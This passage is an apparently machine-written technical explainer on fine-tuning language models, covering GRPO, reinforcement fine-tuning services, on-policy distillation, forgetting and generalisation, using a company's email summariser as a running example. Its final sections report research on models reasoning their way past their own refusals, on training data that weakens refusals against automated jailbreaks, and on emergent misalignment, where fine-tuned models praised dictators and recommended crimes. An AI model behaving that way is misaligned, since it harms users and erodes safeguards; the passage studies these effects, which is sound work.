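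Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a tiny difference in scores into a large advantage. If four summaries score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, more than C got above. When the scores come from an AI judge, a difference that small is probably noise. Some later versions of GRPO leave out the division.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every score is the same, because every advantage is then zero. If a stricter grader gave 1 to C and 0 to anything else, and the model wrote C with a probability of 0.1, 66% of groups of four would contain no C, as would 19% of groups of 16. If the model never wrote C, no amount of this training would help. Emails that the model always summarises perfectly are equally useless for training. The company therefore needs emails of medium difficulty, a grader that gives partial credit, or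 some supervised fine-tuning beforehand so that C is no longer rare.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning as a service

OpenAI sold this kind of training as reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), on a platform that it is now closing. A customer uploaded prompts and defined a grader. The platform sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them, and updated the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RFT worked only with o4-mini, a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's guide, it also required experts to agree on what an ideal answer looks like.

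The guide uses the example of an invented company that must answer customers' questions about its security. The model must reply "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain its reply using a policy document. Half of the score depends on whether the reply exactly matches the correct one. The other half comes from a second model, GPT-4o, which rates the explanation from 0 to 1 using a rubric with five levels and several worked examples.

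The example also shows how hard it is to write a good rubric. One question asks whether the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy doesn't mention, so the correct reply is "needs review". The rubric gives a score of 0 to explanations that are completely wrong, irrelevant or make up details of the policy. But one of its worked examples gives 0.5 to an answer that simply states that the company encrypts data in transit. If the reply were also wrong, that answer would still earn 0.25 overall. If the other answers in its group scored 0, training would reinforce the made-up claim.

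Graders that give partial credit for matching words have similar problems. In a worked example on medical answers, OpenAI (2025) combined a strict grader that accepts only exact matches with a softer one that measures overlap in wording. The softer grader reasonably gives some credit to "gouty arthritis" when the expected answer is "gout". But such a grader would also give the company's model a lot of credit for "Refund not wanted" when the right answer was "Refund wanted". Using both graders is safer than using either alone, but the company should still read some of the highest-scoring answers.

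OpenAI advises customers to watch the average score on a fixed validation set. The average on the training prompts varies from step to step because each step uses different prompts, and some are harder than others.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek-V4 uses to merge its specialists, grades each token that the student model writes. The grade is the token's log probability under a stronger teacher model minus its log probability under the student, and it replaces the advantage in the usual reinforcement learning update.

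Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) illustrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student solved it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's grades were lowest at the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong answer got no penalty, because it followed from what the student had already written. A grader that checked only the answer would have marked the whole text as wrong.

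The method also takes little compute. The student, usually the smaller model, generates all the text. The teacher only has to process each answer once, and it can grade unfinished answers.

Thinking Machines Lab took inspiration from Qwen3's developers, who reported these results for an 8-billion-weight model. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

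| | No further training | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 score | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond score | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU-hours of further training | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher on both tests at a tenth of the cost. The saving is more impressive than the seven-point lead on AIME'24, because that test has only 30 problems.

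Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on 400,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more supervised fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million solutions and 9 to 30 times as much computing. The lower figure applies if the solutions already exist, and the higher one includes the computing needed to generate them. Both figures are rough because they extend a trend line from smaller runs.

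Another of its experiments compares distillation with reinforcement learning more directly. The lab trained a base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 gradient steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70, and the lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computing. That figure excludes the computing used to train the teacher, which is still needed to find good solutions by trial and error before a student can learn them quickly.

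Distillation can also work with very few prompts. The lab trained the same base model on a single mathematics problem, using 5,120 attempts over 20 steps, and the model nearly matched the teacher's score on AIME'24. Repeating one problem in ordinary reinforcement learning often teaches the model only to memorise the answer. In distillation, the student has to match the teacher's probabilities at every token of thousands of different attempts, so it can learn much more from each problem.

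Thinking Machines Lab calls the grades "unhackable" because the student can only score well by writing what the teacher would probably write. This rules out outputs like summary D, unless the teacher would write them. It doesn't protect against the teacher's faults, so a teacher that flatters users will produce a student that does too.

A teacher model with high scores can still train a student poorly. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that distillation succeeds only if the student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities beyond what the student has already met in training. A bigger model from the same family may lack such new abilities even if it scores higher. When distillation fails, the paper recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and choosing prompts that suit the teacher.

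The company could use a large open model with many example summaries in its prompt as the teacher, and a small model with no examples as the student. The teacher must be open because the method requires its probability for each token of the student's text. Like GRPO, distillation can only grade what the student writes, so the company should first fine-tune the student on a few summaries.

### What each method needs

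| Method | Training signal | What the company must supply | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Every token of an example answer | Demonstrations | People or other models, before training |
| Rated samples (FeedME) | Every token of a top-rated answer | Ratings of many answers | Earlier models, before training |
| Best-of-n | None, as the weights don't change | A reward model | The model itself, n answers for every request |
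| Rejection sampling | Every token of the highest-scoring answers | Prompts and a reward model | The starting model, before each round of training |
| DPO | One choice between two answers | Comparisons from people or an AI judge | Any models, before training |
| RLHF with PPO | One score per answer | Comparisons for the reward model, and prompts | The current policy, throughout training |
| GRPO with a grader | One score per answer, relative to its group | Prompts and a grader | The current policy, several answers per prompt |
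| On-policy distillation | A grade for every token | Prompts and a teacher with readable probabilities | The current student, throughout training |

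## What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so training on one task can make it worse at the rest. Researchers call this forgetting.

### A nutrition model that treats any text as a meal

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three models to estimate the carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy in a meal from a written description. Each model trained ten times on the same 40,000 English descriptions. The prompt also told the model to flag any input unrelated to food. Qwen3-8B flagged 99.6% of non-food inputs before training but only 10.7% afterwards, and the trained model gave a carbohydrate value even for "Hello, world!".

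That was the largest drop of the three. These are the averages for all three models, with the results of a remedy in the last column:

| | Original model | After SFT | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out non-food input | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |
| Answers in the language of the query | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |
| Average error on English meals (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |

The training set contained only meals, and the company could make the same mistake. If all 200 of its example emails contain a problem and a request, the fine-tuned model may invent both when it receives an out-of-office reply. Adding a few such emails to the training set, with the right response to each, would be an easy precaution.

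But the company can't add examples for every ability the model might lose. Tang and colleagues also tested 16 published models that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics or programming. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, the average score fell from 71.3% to 52.7% for the mathematics models and from 75.0% to 45.1% for the programming models.

### SFT-as-context: asking both models

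The remedy in the table needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers the query. The original model then receives the query, that answer and fixed instructions, and writes the final answer. The instructions for nutrition are to treat the fine-tuned model's estimate as usually better than the original model's own guess, and to change the numbers only if there is an obvious error.

This kept most of the accuracy gain and restored nearly all of the lost behaviour. A second look at the question wasn't enough by itself. When the original models received their own first answers as context, their average error was 36.6, no better than before. When the fine-tuned models received their own answers, they pointed out only 17.9% of non-food inputs.

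Unlike sending each query to whichever model suits it better, the method can handle queries that need both models. For example, a meal described in Spanish calls for the fine-tuned model's estimate and the original model's Spanish. But the method doesn't restore safe behavior. When Tang and colleagues gave the original models answers from models altered to comply with harmful requests, the original models mostly followed those answers.

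The company would have to run two models for every email. If it had trained a separate low-rank adapter, the server would already hold the original weights, so running the second model would take time but little extra memory.

The fine-tuned model itself still forgets as much as before. The training method seems to matter, though. In the same paper, the average IFEval score fell by only 0.2 percentage points across 11 models trained with reinforcement learning.

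### RL's Razor: less forgetting at equal performance

A fair comparison of forgetting requires models that have learned the new task equally well, since a model that has learned nothing has usually forgotten nothing. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks.

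Scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost flat as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses on the old benchmarks. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, started out with better general abilities but still lost old skills when trained on chemistry with SFT.

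The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task. The measure reverses the order of the two models in the RLHF penalty, so it averages over the original model's answers. It is convenient because it doesn't require a list of everything the model could do before fine-tuning.

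The strongest evidence comes from a toy experiment with images. A small network first learned to label pictures of digits and clothing. It then learned to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even label counted as correct for any even digit. Forgetting meant getting worse at labeling clothing. The divergence explained nearly all the variation in forgetting, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained much less of it, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58.

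The R² was 0.71 for the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of the divergence and accuracy. They may be right, but the near-perfect fit came from a three-layer network that classified small images, and 29% of the variation in the language models is unexplained.

### The nearest correct answer

Why would reinforcement learning stay closer to the original model? Suppose the company accepts summary C of Dana's email, and also summary E, which has the same content in other words:

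> Problem: Kettle lid cracked on arrival (order 4471), as before. Request: Card refund; must kettle go back?

The original model writes C with probability 0.08 and E with probability 0.02. The other 0.90 goes to A and B, which are unacceptable. Each row of this table describes a policy that always writes an acceptable summary:

| Training | Probability of C | Probability of E | KL divergence from the original |
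|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the model's own acceptable summaries | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| Imitate an employee who always writes C | 1 | 0 | 2.53 |
| Imitate an employee who always writes E | 0 | 1 | 3.91 |

The divergence here is the one in the RLHF penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. For any policy that writes only acceptable summaries, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{p_{\text{ok}}} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ok}})$$

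where $p_{\text{ok}}$ is the original model's probability of writing an acceptable summary, here 0.10, and $\pi_{\text{ok}}$ is its distribution over the acceptable ones, 0.80 for C and 0.20 for E. The first part is the unavoidable cost of getting the task right, log 10 or 2.30. The second is zero only for a policy that keeps the original proportions. An employee who prefers E adds 1.61 without making the summaries any more correct.

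Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and reinforces those that succeed, so it tends towards the first row. SFT moves the model towards whatever example answers it is given. Shenfeld and colleagues call the tendency to find the nearest solution RL's Razor. They prove it for policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward, but the proof assumes a simpler family of models than neural networks.

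If forgetting depends on distance, SFT on suitably chosen answers should do as well as reinforcement learning. In the toy task, the researchers could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the original network's predictions, which they called the oracle distribution. SFT on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. A real language model has too many possible answers for anyone to calculate such a set. But SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off, which also suggests that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm.

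### Retaining by Doing: a wider test

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, or combine numbers to reach a target. A Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the answers used for SFT. The table shows the change in accuracy on the trained task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points. REINFORCE is an older, simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO.

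| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
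| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on instruction following, so reinforcement learning isn't better at everything. The other tasks include two safety tests, so the second figures combine losses in skill with losses in safe behavior.

Chen and colleagues found weaker support for the link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52. Squaring that gives 0.27, far below 0.71, although the 0.27 is for a straight-line fit and the 0.71 is for a curve. Within a single task, more divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. On general knowledge, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39 but only 28.9 at 48.

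Pooling the tasks probably made the correlation look weaker. The same Llama model lost nothing when GRPO trained it on arithmetic to a divergence of 71, but lost 26.2 points when SFT trained it on instructions to a divergence of 61. The same divergence evidently doesn't correspond to the same amount of forgetting on every task. The company could use divergence to compare two versions of its summariser, but shouldn't treat any particular value as safe.

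### What protects the old abilities

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers, makes wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely, and often includes a KL penalty.

The penalty isn't the main reason. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one, and Chen and colleagues got similar results with and without it, except when training Llama models on instructions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the penalty can prevent forgetting only if the current task's prompts are similar enough to the old ones. This would also explain why InstructGPT needed PPO-ptx.

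Lai and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2025. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's group credited learning from negative examples, which are wrong answers that reinforcement learning makes less likely. Chen and colleagues describe the explanation as a claim about a particular way of calculating the advantage. These descriptions overlap because the advantage determines which answers training makes less likely.

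To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | Reinforce correct samples, ignore the rest | GRPO |
| Answers from other models | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

On-policy data made the difference. Both methods in the top row, which used it, kept old abilities well, and both in the bottom row didn't. If negative examples were the cause, the methods in the right-hand column would have forgotten less than those in the left.

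REINFORCE provides similar evidence in the larger models. When the reward is 1 or 0, a wrong answer contributes nothing to its reward term. REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO, which could by itself explain why it forgot little. But on arithmetic with the Qwen model, it gained 11.9 points and lost none, while SFT gained 10.4 and lost 29.2.

Fully on-policy training takes a lot of computation because the model has to write new answers at every step. Chen and colleagues tried a version that takes less, in which the model writes new answers only at the start of each epoch, then trains on the correct ones with SFT. On instruction-following and general-knowledge tasks, two Qwen models reached about the same accuracy as with normal SFT, or higher, with little or no forgetting. Writing the answers only once, before training began, didn't work. Those answers come from the original model and become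 out of date as training changes it.

The company could regenerate its summaries each epoch in the same way, with a program to check the format and staff to check accuracy. A similar approach might help the model retain this house format if the company later adds a second one. Developers often mix old examples into new training, a technique called replay. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends using the model's own answers to the old prompts instead of the original example answers.

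### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues found the result surprising at first, because the usual theory predicts the opposite. SFT and reinforcement learning both move the policy $\pi$ towards an ideal policy $\pi^*$, but they reduce the divergence in different directions:

$$\text{SFT: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) \qquad\qquad \text{Reinforcement learning: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

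The first is the forward KL and the second is the reverse KL. (*RL's Razor* uses "forward KL" for the divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, which is a separate quantity.)

Suppose the ideal policy writes C and E half the time each, and the current policy writes C 98% of the time and E 2%. The forward KL is 1.27, mostly because the current policy so rarely writes E. The reverse KL is 0.60, because it averages over the current policy's own outputs, which are nearly always C. Minimizing forward KL therefore pushes a policy to cover everything the ideal policy might write, while minimizing reverse KL allows it to concentrate on one good option. By this reasoning, SFT should be the better method for keeping old abilities.

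Chen and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a simple picture in which every possible answer is a point on a line. The ideal policy is two bell curves (Gaussians), a large one on the left for old knowledge and a small one on the right for the new task.

First, suppose the policy is a single bell curve that initially covers the old knowledge. It has to move or stretch to reach the new task, so it loses old knowledge under either method. It loses more under reverse KL, as the usual theory predicts. By the time it covers 90% more of the new curve, it has lost 70% of its overlap with the old one, compared with 64% under forward KL.

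In the second case, the policy has two bell curves, one over the old knowledge and a smaller one partway towards the new task. Reverse KL moves the smaller curve onto the target and leaves the other almost unchanged. Forward KL stretches the smaller curve towards the target and shifts probability there from the old curve, which reduces the overlap with the old knowledge by 12%. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve case more realistic because a pretrained language model can already do many different things.

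Reverse KL also began to forget when the new task was further from the policy's starting point, which suggests that reinforcement learning might fail to prevent forgetting in such cases. In the two-curve case, the forward KL run used a learning rate 15 times as high as the reverse KL run, because it failed to learn the new task at the lower rate. Some of its forgetting may therefore come from the larger steps.

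### How a preference for certain words can cause errors

The example answers in SFT reflect the trainer's habits as well as the correct content. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* whether those habits could cause forgetting even if every example was correct. They studied a simple classifier that can express each answer in several ways, just as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" can all answer the same question.

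Suppose the company's model must decide whether an email asks for a refund, and has two ways to write each decision. It scores all four and writes the highest. For an old email that doesn't ask for one, the scores might change like this:

| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No refund" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Refund not requested" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Refund to card" | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| "Refund requested" | 0.8 | 0.4 |

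In the new examples, the employee always wrote "Refund to card" but had no favourite wording for the other decision. Training raised the score of "Refund to card" and lowered the score of the other refund wording by the same amount. The average score of the refund wordings is still 0.8, so the model's overall tendency towards refunds hasn't increased. But "Refund to card" now has the highest score, so the model gives the wrong answer.

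Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen in their classifier when the new inputs have something in common (for example, they all concern kettles) and the teacher favours one answer over the other. A reward for correctness is the same for every correct wording, so if the classifier starts with no preference among them, reinforcement learning doesn't create one, and accuracy on the old task stays perfect.

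The proof leaves out much of what happens in a language model. It assumes that the classifier's internal features never change and that the reinforcement learning updates contain no sampling error. It also doesn't account for how strongly language models favor some wordings before fine-tuning begins. Still, the result reveals a problem with human-written examples that checking their accuracy would miss. To reduce it, the company could ask employees to correct the model's drafts instead of writing summaries from scratch, though none of these experiments tested that.

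### Evidence for other causes

The case for on-policy data isn't settled. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) argues that most comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning change several things at once. It used distillation to vary the source of the answers, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate independently. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the learning rate determined how much the models forgot, and the source of the answers didn't necessarily matter much.

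Chen and colleagues' own results partly support this. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many epochs. The source of the answers may matter less in distillation, because the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token instead of copying a single example. The company will probably use ordinary SFT. It should try lower learning rates first, since they are very easy to test, and consider regenerating answers if quality suffers.

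*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with SFT and with reinforcement learning, then compared the damage to its circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a computation. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits but learned the task more slowly. The paper suggests that preserving circuits may help explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, since the divergence between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting.

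### Erased or suppressed?

A low score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred a Llama model's conversational answers to GPT-4's. The rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on arithmetic puzzles. Two epochs of puzzles may have destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation, or the model may only have learned to answer everything as if it were a puzzle.

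*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities using an invented grammar. Each sequence starts as one symbol, which expands into two, then four, and so on to 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, like six ways of saying the same thing. The researchers pretrained a small language model on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

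They tracked how often the model's output used the deleted expansions. They also tracked whether its representations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, still encoded a deleted expansion as equivalent to one that remained. The two can differ, just as someone who switches to American spelling stops writing "colour" but still understands it.

The deleted expansions soon fell from half of the model's output to almost none. The model's representations stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that time, given a sequence containing deleted expansions, the model could still predict what came next. It lost this ability only much later.

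The two changes depended on the learning rate $\eta$ in different ways:

$$t_{\text{output}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{representations}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

The Adam optimiser makes each step roughly $\eta$. If the training data keep pushing a weight in one direction, it moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a distance $d$ therefore takes $d/\eta$ steps in the first case and $(d/\eta)^2$ in the second. The scaling suggests that a consistent push changes the output, while accumulated noise slowly degrades the representations.

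Suppose the output changes after 1,000 steps and the representations start to fail after 100,000. Halving the learning rate would move these points to 2,000 and 400,000 steps. Training would take twice as long, but the margin of safety would double, from 100 times the steps needed to change the output to 200 times.

Luo and colleagues tested the noise explanation by changing the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The output then stopped changing, but the representations decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the weights towards their original values delayed the decay, or prevented it if the pull was strong enough, without slowing the change in output. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, could make the representations decay sooner.

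They checked the result on real text with a model of 34 million weights. They pretrained it on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its ability to tell a coherent French sentence from a shuffled one began to fail only after about step 100. When the researchers trained it on both languages again, it recovered its French immediately if they started before that point, and much more slowly if they started later. Replacing French with Turkish gave similar results. In two larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the two losses separated in this way only in limited cases.

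These experiments mostly cover fine-tuning that narrows what a model does, such as training it to use a house format. Teaching it something new may have different effects. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after the models learned a new task. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but only 0.56 after SFT. So SFT can substantially alter a model's representations within an ordinary training run, though they may still contain the same information.

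If the company's summariser stops doing something it used to do, briefly training it on examples of that task would help show what happened. A quick recovery would suggest that fine-tuning had only suppressed the ability. If relearning took about as long as teaching a model that never had the ability, the company would do better to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

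## Effects beyond the trained task: transfer and changes in conduct

Fine-tuning on one task can make a model better at other tasks. It can also change how the model behaves in conversations unrelated to its training data. Both are forms of generalisation, in which a model applies what it has learned to inputs unlike its training examples.

### The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

Suppose the company's training prompts always set a 25-word limit, and the company later raises the limit in the prompt to 40. The model's summaries will get longer if it has learned to obey the stated limit, but not if it has only learned to write very short summaries.

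In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on an 11-billion-weight Llama model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The prompt set the value of jacks, queens and kings at 10 during training, and at 11, 12 and 13 during testing. In a navigation task, the model trained on compass directions such as "north" and then had to use commands such as "left". Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the navigation task to a different city.

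The model began with some supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using PPO, and compared the two under the changed conditions:

| Changed condition | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards as text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (cards as images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Commands (navigation as text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
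| Commands (navigation with images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for new commands count correct steps, and the card rows count solved games. Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered them all.

Two details weaken the claim in the paper's title. During reinforcement learning, a checking program gave the model feedback and let it revise its answer. The score on new card values rose by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round, so much of the benefit may come from practice at correcting mistakes. On the card game with images, SFT also did worse than reinforcement learning under the original rules, so its low score under the changed rules isn't purely a failure to generalise.

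Reinforcement learning also depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every run failed because the base model's output was rambling and the checker couldn't find an answer in it to reward. But if SFT on the old rules went on too long, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the model's performance under new ones.

### Mathematics training that helped with science and code

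Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that the SFT examples in that experiment contained no long reasoning. They tested whether SFT transfers better when the examples include it. They had a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model solve mathematics problems and write out its reasoning, then kept 20,480 solutions with correct final answers. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on these for eight epochs, or 640 gradient steps.

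After one epoch, the results seemed to support the slogan. The model had improved a lot at mathematics but only a little elsewhere, and it had become worse at following instructions. With further training, most of the scores that had dipped rose above the base model's. Early in training the model wrote very long answers in which it kept exploring dead ends, but later its answers became shorter and more accurate.

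Ren's team also trained the same base model on three other datasets of about the same size. One had the same problems and final solutions with the reasoning removed. Another had human-written solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps. The last came from Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and included long reasoning. These are the final scores:

| Test | Base model | Reasoning and solution | Solution only | Mixed-quality solutions | Number game |
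|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (mathematics) | 14.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 14.0% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 43.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 38.4% | 53.0% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 52.8% | 61.3% |

Training on the number game raised the science score by almost nine points, even though the game contains no science. Ren and colleagues suggest that habits such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that fails carry over from one subject to another. Training on the mixed-quality solutions lowered all four scores, so researchers who used only such data would have concluded that SFT doesn't transfer.

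The results also depend on the model. With the same data and settings, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse on every test. It kept writing long answers, which suggests that it had copied the form of reasoning without learning to reason better.

Part of the improvement may come from learning to answer questions at all. These were base models, and even the solution-only mathematics data raised the instruction-following score by 7.5 points. A post-trained model already has that skill and can lose it, as happened with the mathematics models Tang and colleagues tested.

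### What survives of the claim

Ren's team also compared SFT directly with GRPO, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. This shows that GRPO doesn't always generalise better than SFT. It doesn't show that SFT generalises better overall, because the two runs used different amounts of computing and GRPO depends heavily on the design of the reward.

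The evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on short answers that all follow one rule can make a model perform worse when the rule changes, and that reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts is less prone to this. SFT can transfer widely if the examples show good reasoning, training lasts long enough and the model is capable enough. Poor transfer after a short training run doesn't prove that SFT can't do better.

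The company's data is more like the card game data than the long mathematical solutions. Its answers are two lines long in one fixed format, and training takes only about 40 gradient steps, so the company shouldn't expect its summariser to improve at anything else. If the word limit might change, the training prompts should include several limits, each paired with a summary that stays within it.

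### How harmless data can weaken refusals

The mathematics training also made all three models that Ren's team tested more likely to comply with harmful requests, and much more so when the training solutions included reasoning. The researchers searched the answers for signs that a model was reasoning its way into complying, such as the phrase "for educational purposes". These signs appeared in 6.3% of answers before training, 31.0% after training on solutions alone and 67.3% after training on solutions with reasoning. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles, and treated its own refusal as another obstacle.

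Ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals too. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, cite earlier work showing this for widely used datasets such as Alpaca. The examples responsible look innocent, so filters that read the text usually miss them. Reddy's team compared gradients instead. A gradient step on a training example changes the loss on an unsafe answer by approximately

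$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{unsafe}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each $g$ is the gradient of the loss on one text. If the product of the gradients is 3 and the learning rate is 0.01, the loss on the unsafe answer falls by about 0.03, which means the model has become slightly more likely to write it. The example can have this effect even if it is only a sum about apples.

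The researchers computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 and removed the 20% that most closely matched unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack that searches for text to get past refusals, and their other abilities mostly held up or improved. Few people would have thought to check some of the removed examples, such as arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing.

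### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals gives harmful answers when someone asks for them. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of flawed examples gives harmful answers even to ordinary questions.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw, and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that models trained in this way praised dictators and recommended crimes. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was still reasonably coherent.

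The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a better estimate of how common the behaviour was, because the researchers had not picked those questions for their results.

One control used the same flawed code, but the user asked for it as teaching material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on either this version or secure code had little broad effect. Flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the result. In the original examples, the assistant gives a trusting user dangerous code without warning, and the model seems to have generalised from that.

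Later work found that the control, the teaching version, can also produce misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on it and found significant misalignment when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on each version, and the teaching version did slightly worse, producing 4.5 to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for the other version. The stated purpose clearly matters in some models, but it doesn't make such data safe.

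### Bad advice, bad rewards and human-written answers

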